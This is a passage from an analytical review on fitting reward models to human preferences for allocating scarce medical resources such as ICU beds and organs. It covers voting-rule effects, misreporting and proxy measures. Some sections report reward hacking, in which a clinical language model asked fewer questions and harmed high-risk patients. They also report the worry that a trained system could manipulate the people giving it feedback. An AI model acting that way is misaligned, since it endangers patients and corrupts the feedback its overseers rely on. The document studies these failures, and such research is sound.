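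Some written scales produce less agreement. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* (2026) tested a scale for use before patients reach hospital and found an alpha of 0.60. Ratings for nine of the 30 cases ranged across all four urgency levels, and all raters agreed on only three cases. Alpha was even lower, at 0.47, for the simpler question of whether a patient belonged in the top two levels or the bottom two, so many of the disagreements weren't small.

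Doctors agree much less about intensive care. *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients and Its Impact* describes a Canadian survey in which 21 intensivists (intensive-care specialists) and 22 internists (who look after patients on general wards) judged five cases. The two groups gave similar answers on average, but doctors within each group disagreed. Kappa for whether a patient would survive intensive care was 0.15 among the intensivists and 0.09 among the internists. Kappa for how well the patient had functioned before the illness was 0.03 and 0.008, respectively. These are disagreements about facts, and comparing only the group averages would have hidden them.

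A low kappa can make disagreement look worse than it is. If two doctors each admit 90% of patients, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. Researchers should therefore report the share of matching answers alongside kappa.

*The ICUPASS Study* (2026) asked 84 intensive-care staff in the UK how likely they would be to admit each of ten patients, on a ten-point scale. The middle half of the ratings covered six points, although some of this spread reflects real differences between the patients. Consultants and senior registrars, who make these decisions, gave ratings similar to those of other staff. Respondents said they would be less likely to admit patients if resources were unlimited (a median of 3 instead of 5), which suggests that some of them misread the question. The most common reason for refusing a patient was "futility", which can be a prediction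 that treatment won't work or a value judgement that the likely result isn't worth the suffering.

An explicit rule can increase agreement between people. In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions for intensive care unit*, raters who used an algorithm to set priorities agreed with each other more than physicians who used their own judgement. But people who follow the same rule will give the same answer even if they dislike the rule, so this agreement doesn't show that they share the values behind it.

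The choice of test cases can also hide disagreement. *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions* classed a case as a typical admission or refusal only if more than 80% of eight physicians (at least seven) agreed. Such cases are useful for testing whether irrelevant details sway doctors, but a reward tested only on them would look more reliable than it is on the patients doctors disagree about.

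### What different groups consider important

Doctors in different roles notice different things about the same patient. In *Physicians' Views and Agreement about Patient- and Context-Related Factors Influencing ICU Admission*, intensivists and internists each marked which of 13 factors had influenced about 200 real admission decisions. Agreement on most factors was slight, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.18. Internists more often mentioned the patient's age, instructions about resuscitation and the opinion of a senior internist. Intensivists more often mentioned the discomfort of intensive care, which they see every day. The two doctors may still have agreed on the decision for different reasons, but a reward fitted to both doctors' decisions could weight the factors in a way that matches neither doctor's own weighting.

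Patients' priorities can differ from their clinicians'. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026), Templin, Song and colleagues cite a survey about cholesterol drugs. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, followed by how they would take the drug and how often. Clinicians ranked those last two as the least important of six attributes. In the US lung exercise, the committee also gave urgency more weight than the wider group of participants did.

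These studies contain little about administrators, who are accountable for budgets and waiting lists. None of them has clinicians, administrators, patients and the public all answer the same allocation question, so they can't show how much the four groups would disagree about a particular policy.

### How a single reward counts votes

Researchers often pool answers from different people without recording who gave them. The respondent's identity then becomes hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the data used to fit the reward. The number of free beds is also hidden context if doctors considered it but it was not recorded.

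*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to comparisons pooled from people who disagree ranks options by Borda count. Under this voting rule, an option gets one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 people rank three policies A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Policy B gets 140 points and policy A gets 120, so the reward ranks B first even though 60 of the 100 people prefer A.

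| Policy | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 × 2 = 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 2 = 80 | **140** |
| C | 0 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If we remove C from the list, A wins by 60 votes to 40.

This happens because training adjusts each option's score until its predicted total of wins across all its comparisons matches its actual total. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their win rates. Here A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model without a penalty gives A a score of 1.24, B 1.55 and C 0. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 40% do.

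B may still be a reasonable choice, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But B wins only because C is on the list. All 100 people rank C below B, so C could be B with longer waiting times. An administrator who wants B to win could add C to the survey without expecting anyone to choose it.

The theorem depends on four conditions:

- There are unlimited data, so the share of people who prefer each option in every pair is known exactly.
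- Every pair is equally likely to appear in a question.
- The reward can give each option any score.
- Training includes a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution.

Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey came close, because everyone judged every pair and each profile had its own weight. Many other surveys include some questions more often than others, which can also change the winner. In the example, A overtakes B if researchers ask people to compare A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

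Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why it matters how often people compare each pair. Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the answers exactly only if the odds multiply, so that if people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, they choose A over C at 6 to 1. In the example, the odds for A are 1.5 to 1 against both B and C, although everyone prefers B to C, so no set of scores fits. Training then finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the real answers, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. The designer therefore influences the result by choosing both the options and the questions.

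### Strong feelings and small majorities

A comparison shows which option someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This benefits the majority slightly but does great harm to the students who need the grant.

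Suppose a health service considers reserving some clinic appointments for patients who live far away. Eighty of 100 respondents live nearby and would each lose 1 unit of benefit, while the other 20 would each gain 10. Total benefit would rise by 120 units, but 80% of respondents would vote against the change.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit using only comparisons, even with unlimited data. The fitted reward gives the right order if the differences between people behave like random noise with the same distribution for every option. This condition is plausible when the differences come from careless mistakes, but not in the clinic, where one group consistently gains and another loses.

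Researchers could ask people how strongly they feel, but then anyone could gain influence by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

### When honesty doesn't pay

Respondents who know how a system will use their answers may have a reason to lie. In the three-policy example, A's 60 supporters could claim to prefer C to B. B's total would then drop from 140 to 80 and C's would rise to 100, so A would win with 120 points.

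The 40 people who favour B could anticipate this. They like A least, so they might claim that C is their favourite. If both groups lie, the totals are 120 for A, 40 for B and 140 for C. The service would adopt C, although all 100 people prefer B to C.

Hospital departments have an obvious motive to favor their own patients when they give feedback. Suppose equal numbers of heart and cancer specialists compare pairs of patients, one from each department, whose claims are equally strong on average. The heart specialists judge each pair fairly and choose their own patient half the time, while the cancer specialists always choose theirs. Cancer patients then win 75% of the comparisons and get a score advantage of 1.10. The cancer specialists may not be dishonest, since they may know more about their own patients' needs or believe that doctors should always speak up for their own patients.

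Siththaranjan and colleagues rely on earlier work on voting for the claim that people have an incentive to misreport their preferences, and they don't test whether people act on it. Survey volunteers with no stake in the result have little reason to misreport, so a pilot survey may not reveal the problem. Misreporting becomes more likely once people have seen which answers bring their department more beds.

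Designers can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by leaving out comparisons that involve a respondent's own patients. They can also combine responses in a way that is harder to manipulate. The heart transplant study averaged its 26 participants' weights. If one participant raised her weight on life-years from 0.37 to 1, the average would rise by 0.024, and if five did the same, it would rise by 0.12. For a single weight, a median would be harder to manipulate, because someone already above it can't move it by giving a higher number. But with six weights, the medians may not add up to one, and rescaling them creates new ways to gain from exaggerating.

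### When everyone agrees and the reward doesn't

Social choice theorists study how groups combine preferences, and they judge voting rules by axioms, or minimum requirements. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to learned rewards. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A must rank higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must produce that ranking whenever the reward model can express it.

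They prove that a weighted sum fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss can break both requirements, even if every respondent ranks every option. An example with two features shows how unanimity can get lost. Suppose a hospital can give extra priority to parents and to patients who have waited a long time, and people value one unit of each as follows:

| Group | Priority for parents | Priority for waiting time |
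|---|---|---|
| 60 people | +1 | +3 |
| 40 people | −3 | −1 |

Everyone would support giving parents one unit less priority and waiting time half a unit more, because the 60 people would gain 0.5 (−1 + 1.5) and the 40 people would gain 2.5 (3 − 0.5). But a survey that covers each kind of priority separately would show only that 60% of people favour each one. Both would then get a weight of 0.41, and the change that everyone supports would get a score of −0.20.

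Asking directly about the change doesn't always make its score positive. If researchers add five such questions for every 100 about each kind of priority, the score is still slightly negative even when all five answers support the change. The score becomes positive if they ask about the change as often as they ask about each kind of priority.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that more flexible reward models can still violate unanimous preferences. This is true of polynomials of any fixed degree and of simple neural networks with bounded weights and any fixed width above one. Choosing the questions differently can help. Under some further assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences if the survey covers every possible trade-off between the features equally often, with differences of equal size, though it can still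 violate majority consistency.

Ge and colleagues propose a different voting rule. It counts how many other options each option beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the options that a weighted sum can place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. In the three-policy example, A beats the other two and comes first, as it would if C were removed.

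This rule meets both axioms, but it is designed to produce a ranking, and many different weights produce the same ranking. A ranking is enough to pick one policy from a list, but a planner deciding whether four short stays in intensive care are worth more than one long stay also needs to know how large the differences in value are.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how far a weighted sum is from satisfying the axioms by adding a correction to each option's score and finding the smallest total correction that works. But each correction applies to only one option, so it can't help with a patient who wasn't in the survey. A second version of the method therefore also tries to reduce the number of violations the weighted sum makes without corrections. On a dataset of real people's preferences, this version had 16% fewer violations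 than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

Complete agreement is rare in a large group, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out, so a reward will seldom contradict a preference that everyone shares. The more practical worry is that the same mechanism can produce a reward that contradicts the preference of a very large majority.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Sometimes no ranking matches the majority's preference on every pair of policies. Suppose three equally large groups rank the policies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three policies the same score, which hides that whichever policy the hospital picks, two-thirds of people would prefer another.

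*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* uses no scores and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. With the three equal groups, that policy chooses A, B or C at random with equal probability. In the 60–40 example, it chooses A whether or not C is an option. The method therefore prevents an unpopular extra option from deciding the winner, but it also lets a group of 51% get its way every time, no matter how much the other 49% lose.

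### Keeping the groups apart

One remedy is to fit a separate reward for each group or person, so that identity is no longer hidden. Nowak cites the Borda result as the reason AllotNet has eight sets of weights instead of one. With separate rewards, the hospital can see that 60% of people want one thing and 40% another, but it has to know which groups to separate and must collect enough answers from each.

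If nobody recorded the groups, a model can still show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of scores to each option instead of a single number. They tested this on chatbot answers that some people had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the unsafe answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of their model did so on only 13% when they compared answers by a score near the bottom of each range, and it was almost as good at recognising helpful answers. Scoring allocation policies this way would favour those that few people strongly oppose, but it could also keep a bad policy in place if every change has strong opponents.

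Learning a separate reward for each person is enough when each person's choice affects only themselves. In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, Zhong and Wang (2026) use a questionnaire to estimate how much each patient cares about a treatment's benefits compared with its side effects, then use that estimate to choose the patient's treatment. The method has so far been tested only in simulations. If two patients need the last hospital bed, knowing each one's preferences isn't enough to decide who gets it.

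A shared policy therefore needs a social welfare function, such as the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules in an earlier section. The rule makes the choice explicit, but it needs scores that mean the same thing for every group, which Bradley–Terry scores don't guarantee. Suppose one group chooses the sicker patient 90% of the time, a score difference of 2.20, while another chooses the patient who has waited longer 60% of the time, a difference of 0.41. Adding the scores gives the first group more than five times as much influence. Its members may care more, or they may just agree with each other more or make fewer mistakes. Making every group's weights add up to one removes this advantage, but this treats all groups as if they cared equally.

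### A learned weight for doctors and the community

Templin and colleagues try to learn how much each group should count. Their system, PiPrO, makes one prediction from a description written for the community and another from a description written for physicians. It combines them as

α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

where α is between 0 and 1. The study is a simulation of 10,000 cases in which the system predicts an outcome such as whether a patient will take her medication. A language model, Llama 3.1, supplied numerical representations of the cases. Simulated community members gave feedback on every case but sometimes gave the wrong answer at random. Simulated physicians judged only a few cases and were sometimes too optimistic that patients would take their medication.

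The system learned α from how often its predictions agreed with each group. It gave physicians more weight when the community's answers became noisier, and gave the community more weight when physicians became more biased. When both got worse, α stayed near 0.5.

That behaviour is sensible if the groups disagree about facts, because the simulation contains a true answer and each group reports it with errors. It doesn't show how to handle a disagreement about values. If patients want fewer injections and doctors want the most effective drug, neither group is making a mistake, and a system that measured each group against a single right answer would wrongly treat one group's priorities as noise or bias.

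Even for facts, the learned weight α wasn't the most accurate. When only one group's feedback was poor, α moved close to 0 or 1, although values between about 0.4 and 0.6 gave the smallest prediction errors. This is probably because α also weights the two groups' approval in the reward used for training. Suppose the predictions match the community's answers 90% of the time and the physicians' 80%. With α at 0.5 the reward is 0.85, but with α at 1 it is 0.90. The system can therefore raise its reward by putting all the weight on the group whose answers its predictions already match more often.

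The formula could still be useful. A hospital could choose α openly, publish it and show how the policy would change at other values. It would then be clear that people had chosen the value and could be asked to defend it.

### Talking before voting

Deliberation lets people change their minds before anyone combines their answers. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues developed WeBuildAI (2019), a framework for involving the people affected by an algorithm in its design, and applied it to the distribution of donated food. Ge and colleagues cite it as an example of a process that infers each participant's full ranking from a few comparisons and then applies a voting rule. Each participant has her own model, so she can see where her priorities differ from other people's before the vote, and the organisers have to say which voting rule they use.

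Discussion should help most with disagreements about facts. The Canadian doctors who disagreed about survival could look at the results for similar patients and then answer again. If they still disagreed, the remaining difference would be better evidence of what they value. Some people in the kidney interviews changed their opinion without hearing anyone else's view.

If internists already give weight to a senior colleague's opinion, though, a junior doctor or a patient may not contradict that colleague in a meeting. Collecting private answers before and after the discussion would show whether people had changed their minds for a reason or had all moved towards the most senior person's view.

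Participants could also help write the list of options. Templin and colleagues describe a tradition of public-health research in which community members take part from the start, including in setting the research agenda. An extra option or a different mix of questions can change the winner, so a community that joins only to answer the survey may be too late to influence the most important choices.

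### Does counting preferences make an allocation just?

A more basic objection is that an allocation can be unjust even if most people want it. People tend to favour those who resemble them, and Nowak cites a meta-analysis that found an average bias of about a third of a standard deviation. Suppose 70% of respondents belong to one ethnic group and 30% to another, and each person chooses the patient from her own group 60% of the time when patients from the two groups have equal claims. The larger group's patient then wins 54% of comparisons. The two patients' scores differ by only 0.16, but a policy that always gives the organ to the higher-scoring patient will choose the larger group's patient every time the two are otherwise equal.

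Better voting rules don't solve this, because the problem is in the preferences themselves. If 90% of respondents would refuse a disabled patient a ventilator because he is disabled, we wouldn't usually say that the vote made the refusal fair. Recruiting more people doesn't solve it either, unless it changes the balance between the groups. People who need the resource may also be too ill, too young or too poor to take part in a survey.

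One reply is that if the public's preferences don't set the policy's weights, those of a programmer, a committee or a hospital manager will. Nowak therefore argues that a rule written in software should reflect the judgement of people from many cultures rather than its author's personal preferences. He also acknowledges that the choice of criteria for a model is itself a moral one, and supports this with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no way of combining rankings can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once.

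This reply shows why asking many people may be better than asking a few, but not that their answer will be just. In a stronger version, the hospital first rules out some reasons for refusing care, such as race or disability, and then uses people's preferences to choose among the remaining policies. People will also disagree about which reasons to rule out, but courts, legislators and ethics committees can debate this in public and give reasons for their decisions, whereas a fitted weight comes without reasons. The hospital still has to check the results, because other features can act as proxies for race.

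Nowak adds a safeguard for individual cases. His system can queue people for human review but can't reject anyone on its own. This safeguard helps only if the reviewer has the time and authority to change the order of the queue. When the money runs out, a family at the bottom gets nothing, even if the system never rejected them.

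## How a learned reward misallocates

A hospital that has settled whose preferences count can still treat the wrong patients. A fitted reward is an estimate, and the optimiser favours the patients with the highest estimates. Some of these patients have strong claims, but others have claims that the reward overestimates. Some of the resulting failures have occurred in working allocation systems, while others have appeared only in experiments with language models or are predictions.

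### Selecting high scores also selects errors

Suppose 1,000 people need a treatment and only 100 can have it. Each person has a true priority, which nobody can observe, and a score that equals the true priority plus an error. Priority and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The 100 people with the highest scores average 2.48 on the score but only 1.24 in true priority. With perfect knowledge, the hospital could have reached 1.755. Only about 47 of the 100 people it treats are among the 100 with the strongest claims. The figures come from three steps:

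1. The variances of priority and error add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41.
2. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.755 × 1.41 = 2.48 for the scores.
3. Half of the variance in the scores comes from true priority, so on average half of a high score is real.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both averages are zero, it is

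expected true priority = score × Var(priority) / [Var(priority) + Var(error)]

The overstatement grows as places become scarcer. With only ten places, the people chosen average about 3.77 on the score and 1.88 in true priority. Their true priority is still higher than with 100 places, so this kind of error reduces the benefit of strict selection but doesn't make it harmful.

If the errors are equally large for everyone, the hospital can correct its forecast by halving all the scores, and the same people get treated. But if a survey covered some patients better than others, the correction changes who is chosen. Suppose the 1,000 people belong to two groups of 500 with equally strong claims. Respondents judged many patients like those in the first group but few like those in the second, so the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group and 1.5 in the second.

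The hospital can use the raw scores or shrink them towards the average by applying the formula to each group. The formula multiplies the first group's scores by 0.80 and the second group's by 0.31.

| How the hospital fills 100 places | First group | Second group | Average true priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 24 | 76 | 1.10 |
| Highest shrunken scores | 76 | 24 | 1.33 |
| Best 50 from each group | 50 | 50 | 1.27 |

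Raw scores favour the second group because large errors push more of its members to the top. Shrinking the scores reverses the result, because hardly anyone in that group has enough evidence to support a high score. Shrinking can also happen in software without anyone noticing. For instance, a standard penalty on large weights pulls the weight of a rarely surveyed feature towards zero, because there are few answers to counteract the penalty.

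Shrinking is the best available correction if the hospital wants the highest average priority. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that a score equal to the expected true value, given all the comparisons, stays right on average even after selection. But shrinking requires the hospital to know how large the errors are, and people in the second group lose places only because the survey collected fewer answers about them. Equal quotas would lower the average priority only slightly in this example (by 0.06), but they make sense only if the groups' claims are equally strong. Collecting more answers about the second group would improve the choice without a quota.

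This failure follows from arithmetic, so it affects any system that ranks people by uncertain scores. Its size in real allocations is hard to measure because nobody can observe people's true priority.

### When further optimisation makes things worse

In reward overoptimisation, the result people wanted gets worse while the learned reward keeps rising. Independent, normally distributed errors can't cause this, because under the formula a higher score always means a higher expected priority.

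Gao and colleagues measured it in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a large reward model played the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons and optimised a language model against them. The large model's score, which stood for the truth, first rose and then fell. For one method of optimisation, best-of-n sampling, they found that the true reward followed

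R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d reaches 5.

Best-of-n sampling means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Giving a heart to the highest-scoring of n patients is the same operation, with a lottery among those patients as the baseline. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.05 for 20 patients and 5.91 for 1,000. A chatbot's designers can reduce n if the results get worse. A transplant service can't choose how many people need a heart, but it can select less strictly by drawing lots among the highest-scoring patients.

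Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. Allocation measures can have similar flaws. For example, the heart transplant study's measure of waiting-list survival leaves out transplant recipients. This omission may hardly matter for policies close to current practice, but a stronger optimiser could exploit it.

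Chat training usually limits such effects with the KL penalty, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the original model, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. Under simplified assumptions, they calculate that splitting the optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the true reward in reinforcement learning. The extra rounds reduce the later decline but not the loss from random error.

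The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar rise and fall with methods such as direct preference optimisation. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it.

Aouad and colleagues asked how many comparisons it takes to support a given amount of optimisation. In their theoretical model, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

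σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all options that are available in a given decision. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit without more data, and even then it rises slowly.

They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. The best gain closely followed √log M, which grows by only 40% as the number of comparisons, M, rises from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest models, log M fitted about as well, so the experiments are stronger evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula.

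These numbers may be too pessimistic for allocation. The theory assumes that the true values of different options are unrelated, but a weight on waiting time learned from one pair of patients applies to all others. Gao and colleagues also found that reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but they were training neural networks. The participants in the heart transplant study gave only about 1,000 answers in total, but those answers had to determine just six weights.

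All of these experiments measured success with a model's judgements. Gao and colleagues point out that this misses a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want. None of the allocation studies described so far tracked people's approval of a policy as optimisation increased, so reward overoptimisation in allocation remains a prediction.

### A better average with worse emergencies

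An accurate reward can also lead to harm if the optimiser raises the average while leaving a few patients worse off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) trained a medical language model on simulated patients whose condition it could learn only by asking questions. After each question, the model either asked another or chose an action, such as emergency treatment. Its reward was the action's value for the patient's condition, taken from a hand-written table, minus 0.03 for each question asked. An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore earned 0.81.

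In two of the three tasks, reinforcement learning on this reward raised the average while the results for high-risk patients got worse:

| Task and stage | All patients | High-risk patients | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, after training | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Repeat prescriptions, before training | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
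| Repeat prescriptions, after training | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

The model had learned to ask fewer questions. In the prescription task, only seven of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so their losses lowered the overall average by 0.019, and the gains from asking the others fewer questions easily outweighed that. The best possible policy for diagnosis asks about 3.9 questions.

Murphy and Saenz describe such behaviour as exploiting the reward. This differs from reward overoptimisation because the reward was correct by definition and did go up. The model did what was rewarded, and the reward gave no extra weight to emergencies. The evidence is also limited, as the diagnosis test included only two high-risk patients. In the third task, on blood thinners, patients at high risk of a clot did better after the model was trained, but apparently because it treated aggressively, not because it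 asked better questions.

As a remedy, Murphy and Saenz gave the model extra credit during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the diagnosis task, this raised the overall average to 0.313 and left the high-risk result almost unchanged at 0.157. The right amount of credit was hard to find. For blood thinners, the model asked 1.2 questions with a small credit and 4.1 with a large one, while the best policy asks about 2.8.

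The patients in these simulations didn't compete for a shared budget, but the same thing could happen when a nurse has to divide an hour among patients and the reward adds up their results. Reporting results for high-risk patients separately would reveal it, if the test includes enough of them. An egalitarian or Gini rule could give the worst-off more weight from the start.

### When a measure replaces the goal

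A learned reward can predict its target accurately and still misallocate if the target isn't what people care about. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found this in an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted health costs and treated them as a measure of health needs. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

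Suppose two patients are equally ill, but care for the first will cost $10,000 and care for the second only $7,000, because the second has trouble getting appointments. A model that predicts costs perfectly would still rank the first patient higher. Better cost data would make this error more consistent instead of removing it.

The UK's system for donated livers shows how a technical choice can have a similar effect. Since 2018, the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to decide who is offered most livers from brain-dead donors. The score is the difference between how long a patient is predicted to live with and without the transplant, based on seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the predictions stop at five years.

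Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without one and 15 with one.

| Patient | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 35 − 3 = 32 years | 5 − 3 = 2 years |
| Aged 65 | 15 − 1 = 14 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |

The cap reverses their order. In modelling based on about 1,800 patients assessed in Edinburgh, the score predicted that patients aged 60 or over would survive a median of 263 days without a transplant, compared with 861 days for those aged 25 to 49. With a transplant, it predicted that both groups would survive close to 1,600 of the 1,826 days it counted. The score therefore depends mostly on how soon a patient would die without a transplant, although its designers wanted it to reflect both need and benefit.

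According to Narayanan and colleagues, the designers chose five years because longer records weren't readily available. A patient group warned in 2015 that the cap would underestimate the benefit to younger people. One liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than people over 60.

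The score's defenders can point to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, in which Allen, Taylor and colleagues found that fewer people died on the waiting list in the first two years of the new scheme than before it, and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. The reform also replaced regional sharing with a national list, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the score. Even if all of it did, the result wouldn't settle whether the livers went to the right people. The age pattern might be acceptable to someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths in the next few years but not to someone who wants to maximise years of life.

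It is also unclear how much more the young would gain over a longer period. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* puts the gain at 6.43 years for patients aged 30 to 49 and 6.30 years for those aged 50 to 69. The study compares people who did and didn't receive a transplant, who may have differed in other ways, and its measure of survival also stops at a cut-off. Still, the figures suggest that the two age groups might gain about the same amount over a longer period.

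Neither algorithm learned from preference comparisons, but both are relevant because a learned reward also depends on measures that somebody else has chosen. The participants in the heart transplant study gave the most weight to life-years gained. If the researchers had counted only the first five years, the policy would have favoured older patients even if the participants had answered every question perfectly, and neither more answers nor a better voting rule would have helped.

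Showing people the results for each group gives them a chance to catch such mistakes. Participants in the critical-care study saw how beds were allocated by age. If people saw transplant rates the same way, they could object to the low rate among the young without knowing about the cap. But designers have to think of the right groups to show, and someone has to act on the objections. The liver scheme went ahead with the cap despite the patient group's warning.

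Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the age bias:

- Collect more and better data, which could extend the horizon.
- Require the recipients' ages to match a distribution that society considers fair, and optimise within that limit.
- Stop using age in the predictions, which they like least.

The first removes the cause but takes years of follow-up. The second works sooner but requires deciding what distribution is fair, which is a question for the public as much as for statisticians. The third wouldn't lift the cap, and it could leave part of the bias in place because other facts about a patient may be related to age. A 2026 paper, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describes the score as still in use.

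### When a policy shapes its own evidence

Once a policy is in use, it affects the data that researchers later use to judge or update it. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of complications from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did have a lower risk, because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the prediction to give them lower priority would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. Researchers noticed the mistake before anyone used the model.

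The reverse can happen when a policy never tries the better option. Suppose a health service estimates that a phone call raises engagement by 10 percentage points among women in towns and by 8 points among women in villages. The true figure for villages is 15. The service calls only women in towns, and the results confirm its estimate of 10. However many of these calls it makes, it never learns that its estimate for villages is wrong.

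NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* sets out methods for updating the estimates behind the liver score. Data from after 2018 have a similar gap. Patients with high scores now tend to get a liver, so the records contain less about how long these patients live without one. Statisticians can adjust for this if the records include everything that affected who got a transplant, but that is rarely certain.

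A more reliable remedy is to assign a small part of the resource at random. If the health service made ten random calls a week in villages for a year and followed an equal number of women it had not called, its estimate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, just enough to distinguish 15 points from 8. Random assignment is easy to defend for phone calls but not for donor hearts. A lottery for organs might be acceptable only among patients whose claims are too close to rank, and it would provide no information about other patients.

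A policy can also change what people want. Suppose 60% of a hospital's staff would choose a younger patient over an older one with the same chance of survival. A policy fitted to their answers gives most of the beds to younger patients. After a year in which staff rarely see an older patient recover in intensive care, 70% choose the younger one. Refitting the reward raises the younger patient's score advantage from 0.41 to 0.85, and older patients get even fewer beds. The hospital could say it is following its staff's preferences, although its own policy helped to produce them.

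Kaufmann and colleagues mention a stronger form of this worry, in which a system has an incentive to manipulate its human teachers into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that training methods that assume fixed preferences can unintentionally reward such influence. Most of the planners in the studies above couldn't deliberately influence the people who give feedback, because they model only patients. The example with older patients could occur without such planning, through repeated retraining alone.

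Missing data and misleading patterns are well documented in medical prediction. The idea that an allocation policy can change people's preferences is so far only a prediction, although the Tanzanian doctors who stopped considering intensive care because it was always full show how scarcity can change expectations. A hospital could keep its original answers and compare them with new ones from staff who have not worked under the policy. If the two groups disagree, the policy may have changed people's views. But staff who worked under it may also have learned something true about what treatment achieves, so the hospital would still have to ask for their reasons.

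### Beyond the cases people judged

A reward may work well for the patients in a survey and badly for others. Suppose respondents compare patients whose risk of dying is between 10% and 30% without an intensive-care bed and about 5% with one. The respondents favour the patient at higher risk without a bed, and the fitted reward gives 0.1 points for each percentage point of that risk. This works because the patients at highest risk here also benefit the most from a bed.

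In a later pandemic, one patient has a 30% risk without a bed and a 5% risk with one, while another has a 90% risk without a bed and an 85% risk with one. The reward gives the first patient 3 points and the second 9, so the second gets the bed, although it lowers his risk by only 5 percentage points and would have lowered the first patient's by 25. No respondent said that the second patient should come first. His higher score comes from extending a straight line beyond the cases the reward was fitted to.

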